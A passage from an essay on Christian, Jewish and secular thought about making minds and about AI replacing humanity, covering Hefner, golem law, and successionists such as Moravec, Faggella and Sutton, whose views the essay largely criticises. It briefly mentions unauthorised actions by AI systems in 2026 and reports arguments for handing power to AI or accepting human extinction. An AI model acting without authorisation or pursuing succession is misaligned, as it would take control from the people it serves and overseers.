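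Hefner replied to his critics in a third lecture, Metanexus' *The Created Co-Creator Meets Cyborg*. He meant "created co-creator" as a diagnosis, and compared it to learning from a doctor that a red patch on his thumb, which he had feared was skin cancer, was eczema. The patch looked the same afterwards, but he understood it differently. People already change the world and themselves through medicine, genetic engineering and computers, and the dispute is about how to interpret this. Hefner thought his critics wanted to keep humans on the safe side of a boundary that humans had crossed long before, while his admirers enjoyed the freedom and forgot that they were creatures who had to answer for their actions.

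He conceded that the prefix "does indeed border on the obscene" and said he was keeping it for that reason. He thought it also bordered on a proclamation of grace, and that people needed to see the danger and the promise together.

This is a good answer to anyone who would rather not think about how much power humans have, but it does not answer the theological complaint. People can have enormous power over the world without being God's partners in creating it, just as a vandal with a knife has power over a painting he did not help paint.

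Ted Peters, another Lutheran theologian, has a better answer. In *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (Patheos, 2023), he applies Hefner's idea to AI and relies on the belief that only God creates from nothing, however creative our machines become. On this reading, a co-creator is much the same as a sub-creator, and God remains distinct from creatures. If Peterson's stronger reading is correct, the critics have a point, at least if they hold the classical view that God keeps everything in existence. It is hard to say which reading Hefner intended because, as Peterson notes, Hefner deliberately did not set out a full doctrine of God in *The Human Factor*.

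Other critics think the idea flatters human beings. Westhelle, in *The Poet, the Practitioner, and the Beholder*, finds it too neat to realistically describe people who are living on the edge. Hefner also reported a complaint from Africa, India and South America that only people in rich, technological societies get to be co-creators. He took it seriously and welcomed the suggestion that co-creating might become a basic human right. The complaint applies especially to AI, because if building advanced AI is part of humanity's vocation, a small number of people in a few companies are carrying it out on behalf of everyone else without having asked most of them.

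### Theologians who apply the idea to AI

Leo XIV accepts a cautious version of the argument. In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that humans can participate in divine creation through innovation, and that developers therefore have duties. He had made a similar point in a November 2025 message to people who build AI, telling them that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity and asking them to make moral discernment part of their work.

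The step from honour to duty is sensible, because a developer who believes that she shares in God's work cannot also say that she only built what the client ordered. Leo says only that innovation *can* be a participation in creation, so she cannot assume that hers is.

*Towards a Socio-Theological Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (Okeke, 2025) makes a fuller Catholic case. Okeke sees AI as a product of human ingenuity, through which people collaborate with God "in perfecting the visible creation". In his view, humans are the image of God, and AI is *imago hominis*, an image of the human being. He considers it a tool with no soul or will, which does nothing on its own and does not endanger people if they use it appropriately and keep it within boundaries. If he is right, building AI is much like what Bezalel did. But a machine without a soul can still do things its makers did not intend,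 and the unauthorised actions that AI systems took in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does nothing on its own.

Some theologians have been willing to consider AI as more than a tool. One is Anne Foerst, who worked alongside robot builders at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hefner wrote in 2022 that robots will become more like us the better they serve our needs. He predicted that at some point they will function as humans, and the created co-creator "will have created its own co-creator".

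In an interview with Peters, Hefner distinguished functioning as a human from being one. A dog trained to fetch a beer from the fridge is doing a human task but is still a dog. Similarly, members of Hefner's church, whose slogan is "God's work, our hands", do not think that doing God's work makes them God. He also warned that AI could become "demonic", the theologian Paul Tillich's word for something good that turns against itself. People may develop a capability for good reasons and then see it used in drones to kill people. Hefner thought that whoever orders the killing is certainly accountable, but left open whether the machine's creator is too.

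Peters himself cautions that no technology can cure original sin. It is therefore risky to argue that an invention is good because making things is a vocation, since God may call people to make things without guaranteeing that the results are good.

### Whether making a mind is craft or parenthood

A calling to make tools and art does not obviously extend to making minds. Bezalel, the craftsman of the tabernacle in Exodus, owed his best work to God and Israel but had no obligations to the gold he used. Someone who built a machine with a mind might have obligations to the machine as well.

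Christians have long distinguished begetting from making, as in the Nicene Creed, which describes the Son of God as "begotten, not made". The Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan drew on this distinction in *Begotten or Made?* (1984), a book about reproductive medicine. He argued that what we beget is like us and our equal, whereas what we make is unlike us and at our disposal. A carpenter may decide what a chair is for, own it and destroy it, but parents do not have these rights over a child.

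Most AI development looks like craft, in that a company decides what its system is for, sells access to it and retires it when a better one is ready. In one respect it is more like raising a child, because engineers do not write out the system's abilities line by line. They train it on a large body of human writing and then find out what it can do. Michael Sandel praised parents for being open to what they had not chosen. The same openness would be negligent in someone building a bridge, and an engineer building a powerful machine may be more like the bridge builder than the parent.

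The argument from craft works best if the machine has no mind. A Christian can then build it with a good conscience, subject to the duties that apply to any dangerous tool. If the machine does have a mind, its makers are designing someone to a specification, selling that someone's labour and perhaps erasing them later. The closer the builders come to making a mind, the less Bezalel's example supports their work. Hefner's distinction between function and being does not help here, because what we owe a machine depends on what it is, and he set that question aside as too complicated to settle. He did ask, in the interview with Peters, whether we have moral obligations to our robots.

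Someone could reply that making a mind is good because it is like having children. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, suggested something like this in 1950 when he answered the objection that only God can give a soul. He said that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power than parents do, and that both would be providing a home for souls that God creates. This fits well with Catholic teaching, which also holds that God, rather than the parents, directly creates a child's soul.

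Christians have a reason to think God wants people to have children, since he tells the first humans to be fruitful and multiply (Genesis 1:28), but there is no similar command about machines. A builder would be making a home for a soul without knowing whether God would provide one. Comparing AI to children also brings obligations that a company might not like. Parents are supposed to raise children for the children's own sake and eventually let them go, and it would be strange for a company to promise that about a product.

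Tolkien explored the problem in a story in *The Silmarillion* (1977), published after his death. Aulë, an angelic craftsman, is too impatient to wait for the elves and humans that God has planned, so he makes the dwarves in secret. God tells him that the dwarves can move only when Aulë wills it. Aulë answers that God made him with the desire to make things, and he raises his hammer to destroy the dwarves. They cower, because God has already given them lives of their own. God accepts them but puts them to sleep until the elves have woken, because he planned for the elves to come first.

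Tolkien's story of Aulë contains a coherent Christian position, though it proves nothing about robots. Aulë's wish to make minds is innocent at root, but he is wrong to act on it alone. His skill does not give the dwarves minds, and once they have minds, he may no longer treat them as his handiwork. Having minds does not entitle the dwarves to take anyone else's place.

Whether a vocation to create counts for or against replacing humans depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to produce a wholesome future, as Hefner's definition suggests, a machine that could produce a more wholesome one might take over that vocation. Hefner includes the human community in the nature whose good we should seek, which makes it harder to leave people out of that future, but they could live in it without creating anything. If people are called to make things because making is part of being like God, as Sayers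 thought, then a machine's novel cannot fulfil a person's calling to write one, however good it is. Some supporters of successors to humanity would start from Hefner's version. Sayers's version gives believers a reason to resist machines that do all the making, even if they approve of building machines.

### What people report when they create with AI

Psychologists have begun to study how people experience making things with AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies with 651 adults in total, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. The first study had 201 participants in the United States, the second 250 in the United Kingdom and the third 200 in the United States. Each participant recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order, and rated both experiences on seven-point scales.

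People felt less authentic, or less like themselves, when they had used AI. In the first study, the average rating was 6.14 for work done alone and 4.95 for work done with AI. The effect size, which is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person, was 0.69 in the first study, 0.88 in the second and 0.53 in the third. Psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with AI, the average rating for authenticity was above the middle of the scale. In the first two studies, participants also reported less positive emotion with AI (effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.66) and felt less connected to what they had made (0.71 and 0.70). They felt more guilt and shame, although ratings of both stayed low.

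In the second study, which was preregistered, participants also rated how much of their love the work contained, giving 5.60 to work done alone and 3.92 to work done with AI (effect size 0.83). The difference in quality was much smaller (0.28) and disappeared once the researchers allowed for effort, whereas the differences in love and authenticity remained. Statistically, love accounted for about 55 per cent of the gap in authenticity. Love may not have caused the gap, since people may say that a work contains their love because it already feels like theirs. In the third study, Carson and colleagues tried to change how much love people saw in their unaided work by asking some to dwell on the parts they felt passionate about and others on the parts they did not. The ratings of love barely changed, so the study could not settle whether love caused the gap.

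The researchers also did not decide who used AI for what. People may use AI for work they care less about, and would then report less love for that work even if they had made it without AI. In the British study, for instance, 59 of the works people had made alone were handicrafts or hobby projects, compared with 25 of those they had made with AI. Participants relied on memory and live in two countries where the public is sceptical of AI. They were also not building AI, so the studies don't show whether engineers feel that the AI systems they design are their own.

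A vocation is also different from a feeling. Jeremiah complained bitterly about the work God had called him to do, and Aaron may have been proud of the golden calf. Surveys cannot show whether God calls anyone to anything. But if the pattern holds up when researchers assign the tasks themselves, it would suggest that people get something from making things that they do not get from having a good result, and that a machine could not provide it by making everything better than we do. That is roughly what one would expect if Sayers was right, though an atheist could accept the finding too.

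## The case for successors to humanity, secular and religious

Some engineers and writers think that machines will one day replace humanity and that people should be glad of it. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and influential statement of this successor view in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected a "postbiological" future in which the human race had lost its position to "its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion. He thought of the machines of his day as newborns that still needed a parent's care, and he expected them to match human complexity within a century and then go beyond everything we know.

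In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the progress of machines with evolution. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and that the best robots resembled simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold rise in computing power could produce something like a reptile within the decade, and that robots would learn as mammals do within the next half century. In *Robot* (1999), he called such machines "children of our minds". He also expected many of our descendants to become "ex humans" by uploading themselves into computers, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks.

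Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, campaigns for developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes this as an intelligence so capable and wise that we would "gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life. He interviews academics about this on his podcast, for example in Faggella's *Benjamin Bratton*, and holds invitation-only symposia. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes one held in New York in September 2025, where a former congressman told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella answered that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the congressman.

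Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. She concludes that the view is no longer fringe. People go to symposia for many reasons, so the guest list is weak evidence of how many hold the view, though some attendees clearly do. A researcher at a large AI company told her that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems, which learn from human writing.

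In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes "true successionism", which would let AI kill people or override their interests, from the milder "handoverism", which would put AI in charge because it would serve people better. He rejects the first and finds the second plausible. He sees the state as a service provider, so if a robot can collect the rubbish better than a person, perhaps it can also legislate better. He also worries that once machines replace soldiers, a president could stage a coup without needing anyone's cooperation, so he would rather have AI soldiers that were loyal to democracy than ones that obeyed whoever held office. A believer might object that handoverism would deprive people of their share in governing their common future, but this objection concerns a political system in which humans still exist.

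### Whether value lies in minds rather than species

Faggella's main argument is that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss that people cannot imagine, we should let it.

This argument depends on AI being conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. If the successors turned out to feel nothing, consciousness would have ended and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. People who care about consciousness as much as Faggella does therefore have an unusually strong reason not to hurry.

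Even if the machines are conscious, the argument gives us a reason to make new minds but not to lose the old ones, since both could exist together. To justify losing the old ones, a successionist has to add that humans are in the way, perhaps because they use land and energy that could support happier minds. This treats people as containers for something valuable, which may be discarded when a larger container is available. The same reasoning would let a doctor kill a contented patient to make room for a more contented one. Some philosophers accept conclusions of this kind, but most people, religious or not, would take them as a sign that the reasoning is wrong.

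Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to judge value from the point of view of the cosmos. However, the machines would presumably be valuable to themselves too, so the objection explains why humans would side with humans but not why an impartial judge should. Google co-founder Larry Page made roughly this complaint in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

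Christians can't easily deny that non-human minds can matter, since they believe in God and usually in angels. They disagree with Faggella about whether the existence of a greater mind is ever a reason for a lesser one to disappear.

### Whether succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, thinks we will have successors whether we want them or not. He argues for this in four steps in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on the world, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at human-level machines, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

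Sutton's claim about power is open to doubt, because the cleverest people do not generally run the world. He could reply that humans as a species have far more power than chimpanzees, and that superhuman machines would differ from us at least as much as we differ from chimpanzees. His first step is an observation about current politics, and it would no longer be true if governments created what Leo XIV asks for, international institutions that can put agreed principles into practice.

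Sutton admits a succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to think of it positively. He describes a history of the universe that runs from dust and stars through planets and life to designed things. He says people already make intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers would understand what they had made and could improve it deliberately. He thinks humanity should be proud to have started this.

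The contrast does not fit current AI very well, since engineers find out what their systems can do only after training them. Sutton's history of the universe also does not support the moral conclusion he draws from it. Evolution has no final form, so biology doesn't guarantee that *Homo sapiens* will last. But if evolution isn't heading anywhere, machines are not its next step either, and we have no duty to help it along. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development, seems to see that the argument needs something more. According to Vox, he calls the movement a "meta-religion" that has faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. A theist could fairly ask why anyone should obey a universe that, unlike God, does not know or love anything.

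Later in the interview, Sutton says that we should want change to be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition would rule out most ways machines could replace humanity, since billions of people would have to agree. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that succession will happen anyway.

### Whether machines could be our children

Sutton says we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve. In his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes the stronger claim that AI systems are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he writes, a thing's descendants are any later things that it causes to resemble it and to carry on the same tendency. Genes and culture are both ways of doing this. Novels count as their author's descendants. If someone kicks a pebble into other pebbles and sets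 them moving, those pebbles also count as descendants in a trivial sense.

Hanson observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He thinks we should indulge AI because it is inheriting almost everything in our culture that it can. One of his readers replied that he had stretched the word "descendants" without showing why anybody should care. The reader argued that people love their children because of instinct and tradition, and that neither leads them to feel this way about software.

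Hanson's own criteria also count against replacement. He says that the descendants most worth indulging are those who take after us, need our support, are likely to spread and do the least harm to our other descendants. Those other descendants include our human grandchildren. An AI that left them alone might deserve indulgence, but one that caused their extinction could hardly do worse on the last criterion.

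Patel raises a different objection to Sutton's view. He says we would not want to hand power to future Nazis, even though they would be human, so kinship is not enough and we would also need to know what our successors valued. He suggests treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. When Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel says he doesn't think so, but points out that parents manage to raise their children without them.

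### Changing humans or succeeding them

Religious writers often discuss the successor view together with transhumanism and posthumanism, though the three views differ. According to the International Theological Commission, transhumanists who want to overcome ageing and death still keep human beings at the centre, because they want individual people to live longer and do more. Posthumanists, in the strict sense, reject that emphasis and are interested in hybrids such as the cyborg, in which the line between person and machine is no longer clear.

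Leo XIV treats both more loosely, as an "archipelago of conceptual islands". This is sensible because the people involved disagree. The guests Samuel met over cocktails included transhumanists who hoped to preserve some version of humanity and posthumanists who wanted descendants that left humanity behind.

A person can be a posthumanist in the commission's sense without wanting humans to die out. Donna Haraway, whose 1985 essay on cyborgs is a standard text, was a feminist attacking fixed ideas about what is natural, and she did not want machines to take over the planet. Denying that the human form has a special claim removes one objection to succession, but a successionist still has to show that something else should replace it. Transhumanists can bring about succession without intending it. If people kept improving themselves until nothing recognisably human was left, Moravec's "ex humans"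 would have replaced humanity.

The commission also complains that transhumanists think about individual well-being and forget that markets decide who gets the benefits. A biologist at Samuel's table, for example, wanted AI to work out how to merge with us and then direct its own evolution and ours, and he accepted that only a select group would make it through. His remarks make it easier to take seriously Leo's fear that talk of surpassing humanity makes some lives seem expendable, although what one man said over drinks does not show what transhumanists in general believe.

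### Teilhard and Tipler

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, offered a Christian account of where evolution might be going. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 just after his death, he argued that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. He thought human thought had spread around the planet as a new layer, which he named the noosphere. He expected minds to draw closer together until they converged on a final centre, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

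Teilhard wanted humans to be changed rather than replaced, though he can sound like Verdon. He held that true union makes people more distinct, as a good marriage may, so at Omega each person would be more fully themselves. He also thought Omega had to be personal, because people could not find fulfilment in something less than a person.

Teilhard de Chardin's biology is open to challenge. The zoologist Peter Medawar savagely attacked *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1961, and most biologists see no general tendency of evolution towards consciousness, since bacteria thrive without it. The Vatican's doctrinal office warned in 1962 that Teilhard's works contained serious errors, though later popes have quoted him with sympathy. He also hoped that humanity would develop a noble form of eugenics, which suggests that even someone who believes every person has an eternal future can come to favour selecting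 among people for the sake of progress.

Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for his own theory in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He supposed that the universe would eventually collapse. Intelligent life would by then have spread everywhere and could steer the collapse so that some regions stayed hotter than others. These temperature differences would supply energy that grew without limit as the end approached. Computers could then carry out infinitely many calculations in a finite time, so any minds running on them would experience life without end. Those minds could also simulate everyone who had ever lived. Tipler called this the resurrection of the dead, and he called the final state God.

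No human body could survive such conditions, so artificial minds would have to do the work. Tipler therefore comes closest to the successor view among the religious or semi-religious thinkers here, although his successors resurrect us at the end. The cosmologist George Ellis called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. Four years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely. Even if the physics worked, most theists would not recognise as God a being that depends on engineers to exist. They might also question whether a simulation of a dead person would be that person or only a very good copy.

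### Religious transhumanists and Peter Thiel

Lincoln Cannon helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. The association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints but builds on the church's teaching that God has a body and that humans can become like him. In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) writes that many transhumanists want something close to the Christian hope of "embodied immortality and exalted minds". Even those who hope to upload their minds usually expect some kind of working body in the shared world.

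Cannon wants God to raise people together as "joint-heirs", a phrase from Paul's letter to the Romans, and he distrusts any being that would raise itself above everyone else. So he wants humans to be changed, but he would have reason to oppose a single superintelligence that ruled over them, however kindly. Other Christians will object to his theology, since he speaks of "Gods" in the plural and says that only a decentralised Godhood deserves worship. If humans and God differ only in how far they have progressed, technology is easier to see as part of how humans become like God.

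Christian transhumanists outside the Mormon tradition have stayed closer to the pope's views. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, an essay in a Christian transhumanist newsletter, welcomes Leo's encyclical and shares his concern for the people whom technology could harm, but complains that he relies on a Renaissance humanism that may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. The essay looks forward to "truly becoming more than human", but says that this would come through faith, hope and love and would fulfil humanity rather than escape from it. It names no technology that would help with this, so it is hard to say where Leo would disagree. One reader asked why the newsletter did not say "more fully human", since "more than human" sounds as if God had not done enough by creating humans.

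Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, caused a stir in June 2025 when he hesitated to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure. The columnist Ross Douthat had asked him on a New York Times podcast, and remarked on how long he was taking to answer. Thiel said the question contained many others, then answered yes when Douthat put it more bluntly. He added that he would also like us to solve our problems radically.

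Listeners who took Thiel's pause for indifference to human survival may have misjudged him. He went on to say that, for orthodox Christians, transhumanism doesn't "go far enough", because it changes the body when people also need to transform their souls. Someone who expects human beings to be transformed could hesitate over whether he wants them to endure, because the answer depends on whether "endure" means staying as they are. Or he may not have made up his mind.

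The Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler (2025), in *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?*, quotes with interest another remark by Thiel, who said that because Christianity promised a physical resurrection, science could succeed only if it promised the same. Thiel also recalled that in PayPal's early days the whole company went to a party where guests could sign up to have their bodies, or just their heads, frozen after death. Mohler concludes that such projects are substitutes for Christianity and cannot match what it offers. He describes Thiel as someone not identified with orthodox Christianity, whereas Cannon believes Thiel considers himself a Christian transhumanist.

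### Deification as the Christian alternative

The Christian term for becoming more than human is deification, in which God's grace lets people share in his life while they remain human. The biblical text usually cited for it is 2 Peter 1:4, which promises that believers will become "partakers of the divine nature". Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, wrote that God became human so that humans might become god.

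Eastern Orthodox Christians have emphasized deification more than other Christians have, and they have carefully defined its limits. Vladimir Lossky, a Russian Orthodox theologian who lived in Paris, explains in *The Mystical Theology of the Eastern Church* (1944) that God's essence remains forever beyond creatures, but that God really gives himself to them in his energies, or activities. Deified people become by grace what God is by nature, but they do not acquire his nature. Orthodox writers often compare this to iron in a fire, which glows and burns whatever it touches but remains iron.

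Leo relies on the same tradition. In a passage that *On the Magnificence of Humanity* quotes, he says that human beings are "not confined by the boundaries of their own nature" and that they transcend themselves through fulfilment in love. The International Theological Commission titles its conclusion "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". It says that people who know they are finite can treat their limits as the whole truth about themselves, flee into a false infinity or try to make peace with being finite. The commission recommends living with the tension between the finite and the infinite, in the hope that God will give what we cannot make.

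This is a better answer to transhumanists than telling them to be content with what they are. Samuel criticises Leo for locating human value in fixed traits, and points out that our species has been changing since farming altered the shape of our jaws. But Samuel overlooks part of Leo's view. Leo expects people to change more than any engineer has proposed, but he thinks the change consists in loving God and other people, and that they have to receive it.

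A transhumanist can reply that something people make can sometimes also be a gift from God. Christians thank God for a recovery that they also owe to a surgeon. If God heals through surgery, perhaps he could also deify people through technology. The Orthodox answer would be that deification is a relationship with God. A drug may make someone calmer or more patient, but she would still have to come to know God herself. Technology could therefore remove obstacles to that relationship, much as a cure for depression might help someone to pray, but it could not create the relationship.

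Deification is also a reply to successionists, who offer humanity a greater future without humans. Christianity promises the greater life to the same people who will receive it. This shows why a Christian would find succession a poor substitute, but it does not prove that the species must continue, because God could deify everyone who had ever lived even if the last human died next century.

### Whether the incarnation binds God to one species

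Christians believe that God became a human being and has remained one. They say that Jesus rose and ascended with his humanity, and the Council of Chalcedon taught in 451 that his divine and human natures are united without either changing into the other. If this is true, God will not leave humanity behind as a passing stage, and Jesus would still be human at the right hand of the Father even if a machine civilisation forgot that humans had ever existed.

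The Letter to the Hebrews makes the argument harder for a successionist to resist. It says that Jesus came to help the descendants of Abraham and not angels (2:16), which would be odd if greater intelligence gave a being a better claim to God's attention. Traditional Christians have long believed that angels are far more intelligent than humans, but they did not conclude that humans should make way for them. Psalm 8, which the commission quotes near the start of its paper, puts humans a little lower than the angels and still says that God has crowned humans with glory.

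That God became human in Jesus does not imply that God cares only about humans. Jesus was a Jew, and Christians do not think that God's purposes stop with the Jews. Thomas Aquinas argued that a divine person who had taken on one human nature could take on another, because no creature exhausts God's power. Theologians have used similar reasoning to allow for further incarnations on other planets. If an artificial mind needed saving, God might have a way to save it that nobody has thought of.

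Christian teaching about Israel suggests how God might add a people without replacing another. For centuries many Christians taught that the Church had taken Israel's place in God's plan. The Catholic Church has moved away from this view since the Second Vatican Council, partly because Paul writes that God's gifts and his call are irrevocable (Romans 11:29). On this reading, God brought other nations in without casting the Jews out. He might do the same with machines. The incarnation would then be compatible with artificial heirs, but it would count against any claim that God had finished with humanity.

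The argument can persuade only people who believe in the incarnation, and Leo seems to know this. A commentary in the National Catholic Register notes that John Paul II began his defence of humanity with the incarnation, whereas Leo begins with a natural sense of human grandeur. The commentary suggests that people who no longer think highly of human beings will hardly believe that God became one.

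### Resurrection and the ban on being surpassed

Christians also expect God to raise the dead in their bodies. Paul compares the present body to a seed and the risen body to the plant that grows from it (1 Corinthians 15), which implies both great change and continuity. In Luke's Gospel, the risen Jesus shows his disciples his hands and feet and eats a piece of fish. This hope is more bodily than mind uploading, and a Christian who holds it has no reason to regard the body as a mere container from which a mind could be removed.

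However, the promise is about individual people rather than the species. God could keep it whether humans lived on Earth for another million years or died out tomorrow. A successionist might even argue that resurrection makes extinction less serious, since nobody who has lived is lost for good. But by that reasoning murder would not be very serious either, and Christians have never accepted that reasoning. They believe that death is an enemy even though God will defeat it.

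Leo's statement that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" also sounds odd alongside the promise of a transformed life, because the commission approves of people going beyond themselves through openness to God. If Leo forbids every kind of surpassing, he forbids something that the commission recommends and that he himself recommends elsewhere.

He need not mean that. Humans can surpass themselves by becoming holier or be surpassed by something that takes their place, and Leo's wording fits the second case. He cannot mean that nothing higher than humanity may exist, since he believes in angels. Even the ranking of angels above humans is not fixed, because the Orthodox sing that Mary, who is wholly human, is more honourable than the cherubim. On the most charitable reading, the two texts agree that nothing may make humanity obsolete and that God may raise human beings as high as he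 likes.

They do not settle the transhumanists' favourite case, a drug that stops ageing so that people commonly live for five hundred years. Those people would still be human, they would still eventually die of accidents, and no machine would have replaced them. Leo could not condemn the drug merely by saying that humanity must not be surpassed. He would have to show that people wanted it as a substitute for God, and some of them might only want more time with their grandchildren.

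## Jewish and Muslim arguments about artificial beings

Jews and Muslims do not believe in the incarnation, so they argue from other sources. Rabbis have discussed artificial people for about 1,500 years, and in the Qur'an God gives humans their place on earth and warns that he could give it to others.

### Rava's artificial man

The Jewish discussion starts from a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic law and debate. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the fourth-century rabbi Rava says the righteous could create a world if they wished. He cites a verse in which sins separate people from God (Isaiah 59:2), and seems to reason that someone without sin could do what God does. Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. Zeira realises that a colleague made the man and tells the man, "Return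 to your dust!"

Later Jews called such a being a golem, from a Hebrew word for something unformed. The Talmud blames neither Rava for making the man nor Zeira for destroying him. It then describes two other rabbis who studied a mystical work, the Book of Creation, every Sabbath eve, produced a calf and ate it. A little later it expressly permits what they did and distinguishes it from sorcery, but it gives no such ruling on the man. Some readers think the permission covers him too, and others think the rabbis left him out on purpose.

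Zeira recognized the golem by talking to him. The Sefaria study sheet *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* pairs the story with a 1637 passage in which René Descartes predicted that a machine might utter words but could never give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it. Chatbots now routinely give such answers. If the golem lacked human status because he could not converse, anyone who wants to deny that status to a chatbot needs another reason.

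A medieval legend is more hostile to making artificial people. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira make a golem who can speak, with the words "God is true" on his forehead. The golem scrapes off one Hebrew letter, changing the words to "God is dead". He explains that people once made an architect their king because of his skill, then deserted him when others learned the same art, and that they will desert God in the same way once humans can make humans. On the golem's advice, Jeremiah unmakes him, and in one version concludes that people should study these matters to understand God's power but should not put them into practice. The golem fears that human makers will replace God, but does not mention the danger of golems replacing humans.

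### Whether a golem counts in a prayer quorum

Some Jewish prayers require a quorum of ten, traditionally ten men. In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, a legal opinion from around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count as one of the ten. People said that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made a golem.

Ashkenazi first saw a case for counting the golem toward the quorum. The Talmud treats someone who brings up an orphan as if they had given birth to the child, because the Bible credits Michal with five sons whom her sister bore. By the same reasoning, a golem might be the child of the righteous man who made him. But the verse from which the quorum is derived refers to God's holiness "within the children of Israel", which might exclude the golem.

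Ashkenazi inferred from Zeira's destruction of Rava's man that a golem could not count toward a quorum. He reasoned that the destruction was not murder, because Genesis 9:6 can be read in Hebrew as forbidding bloodshed against "a human within a human". He took this to mean someone formed in a mother's womb, though he granted that the verse has other interpretations. But Zeira still should not have destroyed something useful, and a man who could complete a quorum would have been useful.

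The argument is clever but weak, since Zeira may not have been thinking about quorums. It also gives the golem very little protection. Zeira needs a reason to destroy him, but it is enough that the golem serves no purpose. Human beings are supposed to be safe from that reasoning, in Ashkenazi's view because of how they came into the world. A machine could then never gain human standing by becoming more intelligent. The problem with this view is that a child who grew in an artificial womb might not have that standing either.

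Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden, also a leading rabbi, reached the same verdict for a different reason. According to Biberfeld (2020), in *A Made Man*, he argued that a golem cannot rank above a deaf-mute, an insane person or a minor, who are human but do not count in the quorum. Older Jewish law grouped these people together because it presumed they lacked full understanding. One objection was that someone who can hear but not speak counts as competent, and Rava's man seemed to hear, since he went where Rava sent him. In a passage translated by Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, Emden replies that the golem only followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch.

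Ashkenazi excluded the golem because of its origin, and his son Emden because of its abilities. The difference hardly mattered while every golem was mute, but Emden's reason would not apply to a machine that understood what people said to it, whereas Ashkenazi's would. Ashkenazi may have given up his own argument, however. According to *Eating a limb from a live animal created through “Sefer Yetzirah”*, a rabbi's answer to a question sent to a website, another of his sons published a handwritten note in which Ashkenazi said that he had since read the mystic Moses Cordovero. Cordovero held that such a being has no soul of any kind, only bare vitality, and Ashkenazi now thought it obvious that it had no human status.

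Emden also recorded a story about the golem of Chelm, which kept growing until Elijah, afraid that it would destroy the world, pulled God's name from its forehead. The golem scratched his face as he did so. Sapir (2023) takes the story to mean that every golem is bound to fail catastrophically, because "you can't make a golem without using the Divine name" and nobody can control that name. This argument doesn't show that AI is bound to escape control, since engineers don't use the divine name. But the story shows that even Jews who believed in golems, and were proud of an ancestor who had made one, thought that the maker should be able to unmake it.

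### Whether people can make a soul

Cordovero thought it preposterous that a human being could bring a soul down from heaven into a body. But according to Grossman, the nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi Gershon Leiner believed that a perfectly righteous person could make a man no different from those God makes. In Leiner's view, Rava was great but not perfect, so what he made was only an animal in human form, and Zeira was free to kill it. Another Hasidic rabbi, Tzadok of Lublin, gave the golem the status of a non-Jewish human, because he held the unpleasant view that non-Jews have a lesser kind of soul.

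Most of these rabbis assumed that golem makers used mystical powers, but Menachem Meiri, in thirteenth-century Provence, thought that the two rabbis with the calf had used natural means. He wrote that books of natural science allow for making creatures without sexual reproduction, and that nothing natural counts as sorcery. Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority, is baffled by this. He replies that only God creates from nothing, and quotes an ancient rabbinic saying that everyone in the world together could not give a soul to a single gnat. Grossman isn't persuaded, since one such saying can hardly settle the theology. Creation from nothing also seems irrelevant, since no robot builder attempts it.

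Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics, has said that the accepted religious position is that nobody will ever create artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence. He adds that intelligence is only part of human nature anyway. His second point is safer because the first is a prediction about engineering.

### Jewish writers on AI

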